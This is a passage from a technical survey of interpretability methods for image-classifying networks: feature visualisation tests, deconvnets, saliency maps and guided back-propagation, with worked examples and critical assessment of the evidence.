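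Another kind of test needs no human participants. Researchers had already used simple sanity checks to expose failures of saliency maps, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues devised one for optimised images in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They argued that if an optimised image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units across the network's layers as photographs of cats do.

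They tested class units in the last layer of Inception V1, because it is known which class each of these should respond to. For ten randomly selected classes, they made ten optimised images each and followed these steps at every layer:

1. Record the layer's activations for an optimised image and for a photograph of the same class, and compute their similarity, s_opt.
2. Do the same for two photographs of the same class to get s_same, the highest similarity that a good optimised image could be expected to reach.
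3. Do the same for two photographs of different classes to get s_diff, the similarity of unrelated images.
4. Average each kind of similarity over many pairs, and place s_opt on a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Similarity was the Spearman's rank correlation between two images' activations in a layer, which is 1 if all the activations have the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose that in some layer the similarity is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.35 between a cat photograph and an optimised cat image. The result for that layer is (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

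Through the first two-thirds of the network, the results were close to 0, meaning that the optimised images resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of cats resemble photographs of pizza. Similarity increased only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a difference in the earliest layers is not surprising, since optimised images have unnatural colours and textures. But they point out that the difference continues into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, and conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

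That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The check gives every activation in a layer equal weight, including those that make no difference to the class score. Two photographs of cats may share sofas and carpets as well as ears, so an optimised image containing only the ears would score as less similar because it lacks the furniture. The check also covered only class units and one way of making optimised images, so the result may differ for hidden units. But the mismatch is large and covers most of the network, so it is risky to assume that an optimised image activates its unit in the same way as a photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change a unit's optimised image almost at will while barely changing how the network behaves on natural images, so outside auditors should not rely on such images.

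### What the best and worst images can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when optimised images are guaranteed to support correct predictions. They treat a unit as a function f that maps an image with d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly, so a user knows the image x_max with the highest activation, the image x_min with the lowest, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. The user can apply any rule to these four items to predict the activation for every other image.

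One rule is always available, which is to predict the value halfway between f_min and f_max for every image. Its error can never be greater than (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem is that no rule has a better guarantee if all the user knows about f is that it belongs to one of the following classes:

- all functions of this kind;
- neural networks;
- neural networks trained by minimising the average loss on examples;
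- piecewise affine functions, which consist of flat pieces joined together, as in a ReLU network;
- monotonic functions, which never change between rising and falling.

For any rule and any f in one of these classes, the class contains another function with the same four items. On that function, the rule's largest error is at least half the range between the function's lowest and highest activations. A further theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure of predicting correctly whether an image's activation is closer to f_max or f_min.

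Two units that each receive two pixels show why. Let

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both f and g have their highest activation, 1, at (1, 0), where the first pixel is white and the second black, and their lowest, 0, at (0, 1). Their optimised images are therefore identical, but for an all-white image, (1, 1), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The optimised image shows that both pixels matter but not that f depends mostly on the first and g on the second.

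These two functions are affine, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Even the strong assumption that a function is affine guarantees prediction only for functions of a single pixel and constant functions. A user who knows a sufficiently low limit on how fast the activation can change may also be able to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The impossibility result still applies if that limit is at least twice the average slope between x_min and x_max, so the limit helps only if the activation rises fairly steadily from one image to the other.

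The result for affine functions depends on each pixel having its own range from 0 to 1. Erhan and colleagues instead fixed the magnitude of the whole image, which makes the best image proportional to the weights. For the earlier unit with weights (3, 4), the best image (0.6, 0.8) and the highest and lowest activations, 5 and −5, determine the unit completely. But fixing the magnitude doesn't help for neural networks in general, because two networks can have the same best and worst images on a sphere and still give different activations for most other images.

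The theorems describe the worst case. They prove that each class contains a misleading function, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The theorems are therefore consistent with Borowski and colleagues' finding that participants did better than chance. Optimised images can help explain many real units, even though nobody can tell from the image alone whether a particular unit is one of them.

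Geirhos and colleagues found a hint that units are easier to understand when the gradient follows a straighter path. They started from photographs that strongly activated each of 84 units in Inception V1, followed the gradient upwards and measured how sharply its direction turned between steps. The turning angle had a rank correlation of −0.36 with people's accuracy on those units in the 2023 study. This relationship is modest but consistent with the theory that simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes.

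### Random directions and units with several meanings

Most of these experiments rest on the assumption that it makes sense to explain a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because they saw equally clear themes in the images ranked highest by random combinations of units. Such a combination, called a random direction, scores each image by a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, with random weights. For example, if a layer has three units with activations of 2, 0 and 1, and the random weights are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.6, the image's score is 1.6.

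If random directions look as meaningful as units, a clear theme among a unit's top images is not evidence that the network uses the unit to represent that theme. Images with similar content tend to have similar activations throughout a layer, so the top images for almost any direction could look coherent. However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the themes by eye, and a theme that looks clear may not help predict how new images will rank.

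In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume features correspond to single units. They point out that people do better than chance, which suggests the approach is not entirely misguided, but accept that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features. The argument for single units would be stronger if people did clearly worse in the same experiment on random directions.

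The other difficulty is that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, whose 2017 method most of the experiments used, reported in 2020 that networks often contain such units, which they called polysemantic. A unit might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A viewer who saw only an optimised cat would wrongly predict that the unit ignores cars. Borowski and colleagues partly allowed for this by making nine optimised images with an objective that favoured differences between them, but even nine images may not show everything a unit responds to.

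A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. On this view, the choice of unit is as much a problem as the image. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes an automatic measure of whether the images representing a unit or feature have several distinct meanings, and reports user studies comparing its measures with human judgement.

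Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) used the same approach on a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many steps. One feature was most active at three points during denoising. At two of them, the optimised images clearly showed a human figure, as did the dataset images that activated the feature, but at the third the optimised images were plain and uninformative. Agreement between optimised and real images is encouraging, but it shows only that the images that activate a feature most strongly share a theme. Images that activate it more weakly could have other themes.

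### Using optimised images to form hypotheses

Olah and colleagues, who support the use of optimised images, wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues criticise the method but still consider it useful for exploring a network. They recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well.

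It is reasonable to use optimised images to form hypotheses about a unit, because a wrong hypothesis does little harm if researchers then test it. If an image suggests that a unit detects grass, a researcher can remove the grass from some photographs, add it to others and measure the unit's activations. The images can be unreliable as long as they suggest useful hypotheses often enough to justify the testing.

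There is still little evidence that optimised images add anything to photographs in explaining a unit. In a 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, one group saw five photographs and four optimised images, and their accuracy was about the same as with nine photographs. But participants spent only a few seconds on each trial and chose between two given answers, whereas a researcher can spend hours investigating one strange picture.

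## Deconvolutional visualisation of convolutional networks

The deconvnet takes one activation that a real photograph produced in a trained convolutional network and works back through the layers to the pixels, to show which pattern in the photograph caused the activation. Activation maximisation produces a synthetic image, and a viewer can't always tell how much of it comes from the network. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation methods, lists the deconvnet as one of four representative approaches, along with activation maximisation, network inversion and a method that matches units with named concepts.

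### From a learning method to a probe

The deconvnet began as a way to learn features without labels, which Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues introduced in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010). An ordinary convolutional network computes feature maps from an image. Their network ran in the opposite direction and built an image by convolving each feature map with a filter and adding up the results. For a greyscale image y, training looked for the filters f_k and feature maps z_k that minimise

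(λ/2) · ||Σ_k z_k ∗ f_k − y||² + Σ_k |z_k|

where ∗ means convolution. The first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in the feature maps, which favours maps with mostly zeros, and λ sets the balance between the two. All images share the same filters, but each has its own feature maps. The network had no formula for computing these maps, so a program had to search for them afresh for every image.

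Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues trained three-layer networks on photographs of fruit and vegetables and of city scenes. Each layer after the first took the feature maps of the layer below as its input. The second-layer filters included corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third-layer filters included boxes and sets of parallel lines.

These networks had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus added it in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (2011). Because max pooling discards the position of each maximum, they recorded that position in a variable called a switch. To see what a feature map had learned, they found its largest activation over all 3,060 training images and projected that activation down to the pixels, using the switches from the image that had produced it. This was close to the later visualisation method, but the network was still designed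 to rebuild images.

In January 2013, Zeiler and Fergus applied a deconvnet to an ordinary convolutional network trained with labels, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013). By November it was their main tool for studying ImageNet networks. They no longer trained the deconvnet itself, but used the filters of the network under study. Because that network had learned to classify photographs rather than reconstruct them, the deconvnet's reconstructions are only approximate.

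### Projecting one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus used the following procedure:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record the switches at every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position given by its switch, and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, because the network's own feature maps contain no negative values.
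5. Filter: apply the transposed filters, which are the layer's own filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Each value is multiplied by the filter's weights, and the products are added to the positions that the filter originally read.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out unpooling where a layer has no pooling, until the pixels are reached.

Suppose a row of five pixels has the values (1, 1, 3, 0, 1) and the filter is (−1, 2). At each position, the filter subtracts one pixel from twice the next, which gives (1, 5, −3, 2). ReLU turns this into (1, 5, 0, 2). Pooling in pairs keeps 5 and 2, and the switches record their positions, 2 and 4.

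To visualise the 5, we set the 2 to zero. Unpooling restores (0, 5, 0, 0), and rectifying changes nothing. The 5 came from the second and third pixels, so the transposed filter adds 5 × (−1, 2) = (−5, 10) there, giving the picture (0, −5, 10, 0, 0).

The second and third pixels of the input were 1 and 3, so the picture differs from the input there. It shows the filter, scaled by the activation and placed where the filter responded. This is true of every first-layer unit, so for these units the deconvnet adds only the position to what a drawing of the weights would show.

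The rectifying step affects the result once there is a second layer. Suppose a second-layer unit subtracts the second pooled value from the first, giving an activation of 5 − 2 = 3. Its transposed filter turns the 3 into (3, −3), and unpooling gives (0, 3, 0, −3). Rectifying removes the −3, so the final picture is (0, −3, 6, 0, 0). The fourth and fifth pixels are zero in this picture, even though they lowered the unit's activation.

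Zeiler and Fergus also tried a different rule for the rectifying step, which let values through only where the network's ReLU had been active, but rejected it because the pictures were significantly less clear. They noted that the procedure is similar to back-propagating a single activation to the pixels, except for the rectifying step and the omission of contrast normalisation.

### How much of the picture comes from the switches

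The filters are the same for every photograph, and the rectifying step acts only on the values coming down. For a given unit and position, the photograph can therefore affect the projection only through the size of the activation and the switches. Doubling the activation doubles every value in the projection, so all other differences between two projections of the same unit must come from the switches.

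Zeiler and colleagues showed in 2011 that reconstructions depend heavily on the switches. They rebuilt images from the 25 largest activations in a layer after altering the switches. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling region blurred the images, and putting it at the centre of the region made their outlines jitter. Accuracy fell when they used the altered reconstructions to recognise objects.

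The January 2013 experiment in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* supports the same conclusion. The network picks one activation from each pooling region at random, with larger activations more likely to be picked. Under this rule, projections of a horse photograph from the third layer kept their structure and varied only in small local distortions. When every position in a region was equally likely to be picked, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if the change affected the lower layers. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because picking different values would also alter the activations in higher layers.

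A recognisable outline in a projection therefore comes partly from the photograph, so a horse-shaped projection does not by itself show that the unit detects horses.

The method also depends on the network having max pooling. *Striving for Simplicity* reports that networks can do without it. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network that replaced pooling with convolutions that had a step of two positions had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a network of about the same size with pooling. A network without pooling has no switches, so a unit would produce the same projection for every photograph, apart from its position and brightness. The paper introduced a variant of the deconvnet that works on a wider range of networks.

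### The nine strongest activations

Zeiler and Fergus chose feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5 of their ImageNet network. For each map, they found the nine strongest activations over a set of validation photographs, projected each activation separately, and showed the projections beside the matching image patches. They thought this showed a feature map's invariances more directly than the Hessian method did.

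The projections changed with depth:

| Layer | What the projections showed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and combinations of edges and colours | – |
| 3 | Textures and repeated patterns | Mesh, text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes | Dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses | Keyboards, dogs |

Choosing the feature maps at random prevented the researchers from showing only the clearest ones, but the descriptions are still their own interpretations of the pictures.

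They also pointed out that the nine projections for a feature map resembled each other more than the nine patches did, which they attributed to projections containing only the structure that matters for the feature map. The method itself causes some of the resemblance. All nine projections start from the same filter at the top and pass through the same filters below, so they would have something in common even if the patches did not, and in the first layer they would be identical.

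The projections were most useful for the fifth-layer feature map that responded to grass in the background, which would have been hard to guess from the patches alone. However, Zeiler and Fergus did not report removing the grass to see whether the activation fell. The example is also hard to reconcile with an early version of the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), in which they wrote that projections from the upper layers contain little background because background is irrelevant to predicting the class. A feature map for grass suggests that some backgrounds do help to predict the class, perhaps because certain animals are often photographed on grass.

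A classification experiment also supports the impression that higher layers are more closely related to object classes. Zeiler and Fergus trained a simple classifier on the activations of one layer at a time to recognise the 256 categories of another image collection, Caltech-256. With 60 training images per category, accuracy rose from 24.6% for the first layer to 46.0% for the third, 65.6% for the fifth and 71.7% for the seventh.

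### Watching features form

The same technique can follow a network through its training. Zeiler and Fergus saved their network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 passes through the training photographs. At each stage they projected the strongest activation in each of some randomly chosen feature maps.

The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that such networks should be trained until they fully converge. Stopping when the first layer looked finished would have left the upper layers poorly developed.

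Some projections changed abruptly from one stage to the next. Zeiler and Fergus explained that a different photograph now produced the strongest activation. If two photographs produced almost equal activations, even a tiny change in the weights could switch which one was strongest and produce a completely different projection.

### Redesigning the first layer

The most concrete benefit Zeiler and Fergus claimed for their pictures was that they helped improve a network. They started with a copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 network. Its first layer had filters of 11 by 11 pixels that moved four pixels at a time (a stride of 4).

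The pictures revealed two faults. The first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, a false pattern that appears when measurements are too far apart. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels produce first-layer activations that, at a stride of 4, repeat every 20 pixels, as if the stripes were much broader. At a stride of 2, the measurements are close enough to preserve the true spacing.

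Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer. Top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes, fell from 18.1% to 16.5% on the validation set. That is about 800 fewer mistakes in 50,000 photographs, far too large a difference to be due to the choice of photographs.

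It is harder to say how much the visualisations contributed. Zeiler and Fergus used them to make a specific diagnosis, and the remedy worked. But only the aliasing required the deconvnet to detect, since first-layer filters can be plotted directly. They also did not compare their chosen filter size and stride with those a simple search would have found.

Zeiler and Fergus also gave the second layer a stride of 2. The first layer now computed each feature map at 110 by 110 positions instead of 55 by 55, so it passed on much more information. They also restored the many connections in layers 3 to 5 that Krizhevsky and colleagues had left out to divide the network between two graphics cards. They did not publish a separate result for each change.

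The early version of their paper contains a revealing comparison. Its best network kept the 11-by-11 filters and the stride of 4 but had more feature maps in layers 3 to 5: 512, 1,024 and 512 instead of 384, 384 and 256. Together with the later results, this gives:

| Network | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| Copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network | 18.1% |
| Smaller filters and stride | 16.5% |
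| Original filters and stride, wider layers 3 to 5 | 16.4% |
| Smaller filters and stride, wider layers 3 to 5 | 16.0% |

Widening the middle layers helped as much as the change suggested by the pictures. The idea came from varying the layer sizes, the kind of trial and error that Zeiler and Fergus had hoped to make unnecessary. Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), describes these trials before it discusses the pictures.

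The wider layers added many more weights than the change suggested by the pictures, and the network began to overfit, or learn peculiarities of the training photographs. Together the two changes gained 2.1 percentage points, less than the 3.3-point sum of their separate gains, so they probably corrected some of the same mistakes. The pictures were a useful guide to one good design, but the results do not show that they were a better guide than experiment.

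### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus tested their projections by hiding parts of a photograph. They moved a grey square across it and, at each position, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class and the total activation in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. This method is now called occlusion sensitivity. It needs no access to the weights, and the part that measures the class probability works on any image classifier.

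Their published examples are three photographs:

- **A Pomeranian with a tennis ball.** The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both its activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball remained visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball".
- **A car, labelled "car wheel".** The strongest feature map responded to the writing on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.
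- **An Afghan hound in a picture with several objects.** The strongest feature map responded to faces, while the correct answer depended on the dog.

Zeiler's thesis adds an ambulance. The front wheel activated the strongest feature map, but the answer depended on many parts of the vehicle.

Whenever the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the feature map's activation fell sharply. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds" to what had stimulated the feature map, and that this validated their other projections.

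The agreement is real evidence, because a fifth-layer unit in the network receives a patch 139 pixels wide, well over half the width of the photograph, so a projection could easily have highlighted the wrong part. But the test covered only three or four photographs, with one feature map in each, and the fifth layer alone has 256 feature maps. Each feature map tested was the strongest for its photograph, and none came from layers 2 to 4. The test did not include the grass feature map, for which it would have been especially informative.

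The test also checks only the position of a projection. Covering a dog's whole face cannot show whether the eyes in the projection mattered more than the fur, or whether the colours and contrasts were right. A grey square also adds edges of its own, which might raise or lower an activation.

The examples are more convincing as evidence about the classifier. They show that the network used the object itself in these photographs, not just its surroundings. They also show that the strongest feature map can be a poor guide to the network's classification, as with the writing on the car.

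### Eyes and noses in five dogs

The early version of the paper included another experiment with partly covered photographs that Zeiler and Fergus dropped from the published version. It tested whether the network treats the same part of different animals similarly, even though its training labels didn't identify parts such as eyes or noses.

They took five randomly chosen photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each, then the right eye, then the nose, and then random regions. For each photograph i and layer l, they computed the change in the layer's activations,

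ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

where x_i holds the activations for the original photograph and x̃_i those for the covered one. They kept only the sign of each change and counted how often the signs differed between two photographs. For instance, the signs (+, −, 0, +) and (+, +, 0, +) differ in one place out of four, which is a score of 0.25. A low score means that covering the part had a similar effect in different dogs.

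| Layer | Left eye covered | Right eye covered | Nose covered | Random region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.107 ± 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the scores for eyes and noses were lower than those for random regions, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7, the difference almost disappeared.

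Five dogs make only ten pairs, which are not independent because each dog appears in four of them. The ranges for the eyes are well separated from the range for random regions, but the range for the nose overlaps it.

A more serious problem is that the left eye is usually in about the same place in photographs of dogs facing the camera. Layer 5 still has a spatial layout, so covering the same place in two photographs changes activations in the same part of the layer, whatever is covered. Random regions would usually be in different places and so change different activations. This difference alone could produce lower scores for eyes. Zeiler's explanation for the layer 7 result supports this suspicion, because he attributes the result partly to the loss of spatial layout in that layer and partly to the layer's task of telling breeds apart. Covering the same random position in all five photographs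 would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiment was about what the network had learned and did not use the deconvnet, so even a convincing result would have provided little evidence about the deconvnet. The evidence that the projections are accurate still consists of the few occlusion examples.

### Projecting a whole layer

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that their method shows a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer. This limitation matters in the Afghan hound example, where the network's output depended on several feature maps together.

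In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) kept all the activations in a layer and projected them down together. They compared a version of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network with a 16-layer network called VGG, whose filters were only 3 by 3 pixels and moved one pixel at a time. VGG's top guess was wrong for 29.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 42.6% for the older network.

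In projections from successively higher layers of VGG, the background faded and the parts useful for classification stood out. One photograph labelled "mousetrap" also contained a mouse, and the projection from the last layer kept the mouse's head. Yu and colleagues suggested that the network had learned to use the mouse as a clue, since mice and mousetraps often appear together. Such a projection can reveal a shortcut that accuracy alone would not, although covering the mouse would have tested their explanation more directly.

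The older network's projections kept more of the background in the last convolutional layer, which Yu and colleagues thought often disturbed its answers. They based this on a handful of photographs. Some of the contrast between the pictures may also come from the deconvnet itself, because VGG has five max-pooling layers and the older network has three, so the two sets of projections passed through different numbers of switches. Yu and colleagues also found, without relying on the deconvnet, a larger share of zero activations in VGG's upper layers. This fits their explanation but does not show that the inactive units would otherwise have responded to the background.

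## How the deconvnet relates to gradients, and what both can miss

Zeiler and Fergus noted that the deconvnet resembles back-propagation. A month after they published their projections, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* showed that the two procedures differ only at the ReLU layers. This difference makes the deconvnet's pictures sharper, but later studies found that it also makes them depend less on the unit under study.

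### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know which pixels of a particular photograph most affect a class score. This is easy if the score is a weighted sum of the pixels,

S_c(I) = w · I + b

because a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large effect. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near a given photograph I₀ it behaves much like one:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

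This is the first-order Taylor approximation, and a single backward pass computes w. In a network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, the approximation stays exact until a change to the photograph turns a unit on or off, or changes which input is largest in a pooling region.

A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so w has three entries per pixel. The saliency map keeps the one with the largest magnitude:

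M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

where i and j give the pixel's position and k the colour. A pixel with entries of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets a value of 0.7. The map therefore shows how strongly a pixel affects the score, but not whether brightening it would raise or lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this by entering the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. Their network had learned only from class labels and had never received an object's position. For each of its five highest-ranked classes, they did the following:

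1. Compute the saliency map. Take the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's.
2. Use a standard segmentation program to divide the whole photograph into object and background by colour.
3. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

The colour step was necessary because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head. The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object positions. It still beat the same group's entry from the previous year, which had used object positions with an older kind of algorithm and had an error of 50.0%. An entry also had to name the class, so some of the mistakes were in classification rather than location. The network in the paper missed the correct class in 17.7% of validation photographs.

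### The same backward pass, except at the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared the gradient with the deconvnet one type of layer at a time.

In a convolutional layer, if a filter gives a pixel a weight of 2, brightening the pixel slightly raises the filter's sum by twice as much. The gradient calculation therefore multiplies each value passed backward by the filter's weights and adds the products at the positions the filter covered. The deconvnet's transposed filters do the same.

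In max pooling, only the largest activation in a region affects the pooled value, so the gradient passes the backward value to that position and zero to the others. The deconvnet does the same using its switches.

A small change to a ReLU's input affects its output only if the input is positive, so the gradient keeps a backward value only where the input was positive. The deconvnet keeps a backward value if that value is itself positive, regardless of the ReLU's input.

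The five-pixel example used earlier to describe the deconvnet shows the effect. Near that input, the second-layer unit computes −x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅, so its gradient is (0, −1, 2, 1, −2). The deconvnet gave (0, −3, 6, 0, 0). The factor of 3 appears only because the deconvnet starts from the activation, 3, whereas the gradient starts from 1. The zeros for the last two pixels come from the different ReLU rule.

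Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradients generalise the deconvnet, because back-propagation can start from any unit, including the class units in the final layer.

A year later, *Striving for Simplicity* combined the two rules in a method called guided back-propagation, which keeps a backward value only if both the value and the unit's sum are positive. For a layer of four units, the three rules give:

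| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Value arriving from above | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient passes | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided back-propagation passes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active and lowered the activation under study. Of the three methods, only the gradient keeps this negative evidence. Unit 2 was inactive, so it contributed nothing, yet the deconvnet gives it the largest value in the layer.

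Losing the negative values matters because positive and negative effects may cancel. Suppose two first-layer units both compute ReLU(x) for the same pixel x, and a second-layer unit subtracts one from the other. The second-layer unit's activation and gradient are both 0 for every image. If x is positive, a backward signal of 1 from this unit reaches the first-layer units as 1 and −1. Guided back-propagation and the deconvnet's ReLU rule both discard the −1 and give the pixel a value of 1, even though the pixel doesn't affect the second-layer unit.

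Researchers developed guided back-propagation to visualise a network without pooling. The deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of such a network because it had no switches. Guided back-propagation instead uses the record of which ReLUs were active. To obtain switches for comparison, the researchers replaced the network's strides with max pooling after training. Guided back-propagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Guided back-propagation also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet in a network that had used max pooling from the start. The researchers made all these comparisons by eye, and cleaner pictures are not necessarily more accurate.

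### Choosing a different unit

A backward projection depends on the unit it starts from and on what the forward pass recorded about the photograph, namely the switches and the set of active ReLUs. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), tested how much each contributes. They passed a photograph of a house through Krizhevsky and colleagues' network and kept the recorded information fixed while they projected back from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the layer's units.

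For each method (the deconvnet, the gradient and a hybrid very similar to guided back-propagation), the pictures barely differed, particularly for the deeper layers. The clearest difference between layers was how much of the photograph the picture covered, which depends on the network's design rather than on what it has learned.

This weakens the case for projections from upper layers. Zeiler and Fergus chose the photographs that activated a feature map most strongly, and the information that the set of nine carries about that feature map comes from this selection. A viewer could get much of it from the photographs alone. Activation maximisation avoids the problem because it starts from noise and the pattern of active ReLUs changes during the search.

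Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much the recorded information reveals about a photograph. They trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a network's output and some of this information. Using switches gave a 36% lower error than using the ReLU record, and using both lowered the error by a further 15%. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the recorded information to the phases in a Fourier transform. A photograph's edges remain visible if random numbers replace its magnitudes but its phases stay the same.

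The researchers tried eight combinations of backward rules to find out what makes the pictures sharp. Edges appeared clearly only when the backward pass removed negative values. Switches improved clarity slightly, and the hybrid rule without switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet with them.

They then used the projections to outline objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, refining each outline by colour much as Simonyan and colleagues had done. For comparison, they replaced the projection with the same blurred spot for every photograph. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the area that either one covers:

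| Starting point for the outline | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% |
| Hybrid rule | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| The same blurred spot every time | 46.3% |

The deconvnet was hardly better than the spot. The gradient was clearly better, so it does help locate the main object, but colour and a fixed guess about position achieve most of the gradient's score without any network.

### How a network with random weights can redraw its input

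In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why the sharper pictures look so much like the photograph. They proved that in an untrained convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided back-propagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

The two-pixel patch (1, 0) shows why. Suppose the first layer has filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter appears twice, connected to the class score once with weight 1 and once with weight −1, so the class score is 0 for every patch.

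- The gradient is (0, 0), because the two copies of each filter cancel.
- Guided back-propagation drops the copies with a weight of −1 and the filters that did not respond to the patch. That leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch.
- The deconvnet also drops the negative copies, but it keeps all four filters, which add up to (0, 0).

In a large random network, the gradient does not cancel exactly and looks like noise. The filters that respond to a patch all point roughly towards it, so when a method adds them with only positive weights, their other components average out and the patch remains.

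Without pooling, the deconvnet also produces noise in a random network. Max pooling changes this because its switches tend to select positions where the filter responded, much as the ReLU record does in guided back-propagation. The switches don't match that record exactly, which may explain the odd textures in some deconvnet pictures.

The experiments agreed with the theory. In a random network with one layer of 256 filters, only guided back-propagation gave a recognisable picture of a cat. Adding max pooling made the deconvnet's picture recognisable too. In a random version of the 16-layer network VGG-16, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph. Small filters matter because a few hundred can cover the possible directions of a small patch reasonably well. A network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the entire image, gave a worse picture than a convolutional network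 with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. When Nie and colleagues added trained layers to a random VGG-16 from the bottom up, each added group of convolutional layers removed more of the background from the picture, but training the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. Guided back-propagation therefore reflects some of what the convolutional layers have learned, but very little of how the network chooses between classes.

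For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they also compared the pictures produced for two randomly chosen class scores. The average distance between the two pictures was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided back-propagation, in both the random and the trained VGG-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient, too, hardly depends on the chosen class, which seems to conflict with this result. But they judged a few pictures by eye, and two noisy pictures can cover the same object while differing at almost every pixel.

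### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the concern into two tests for any method of this kind. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should differ in both comparisons.

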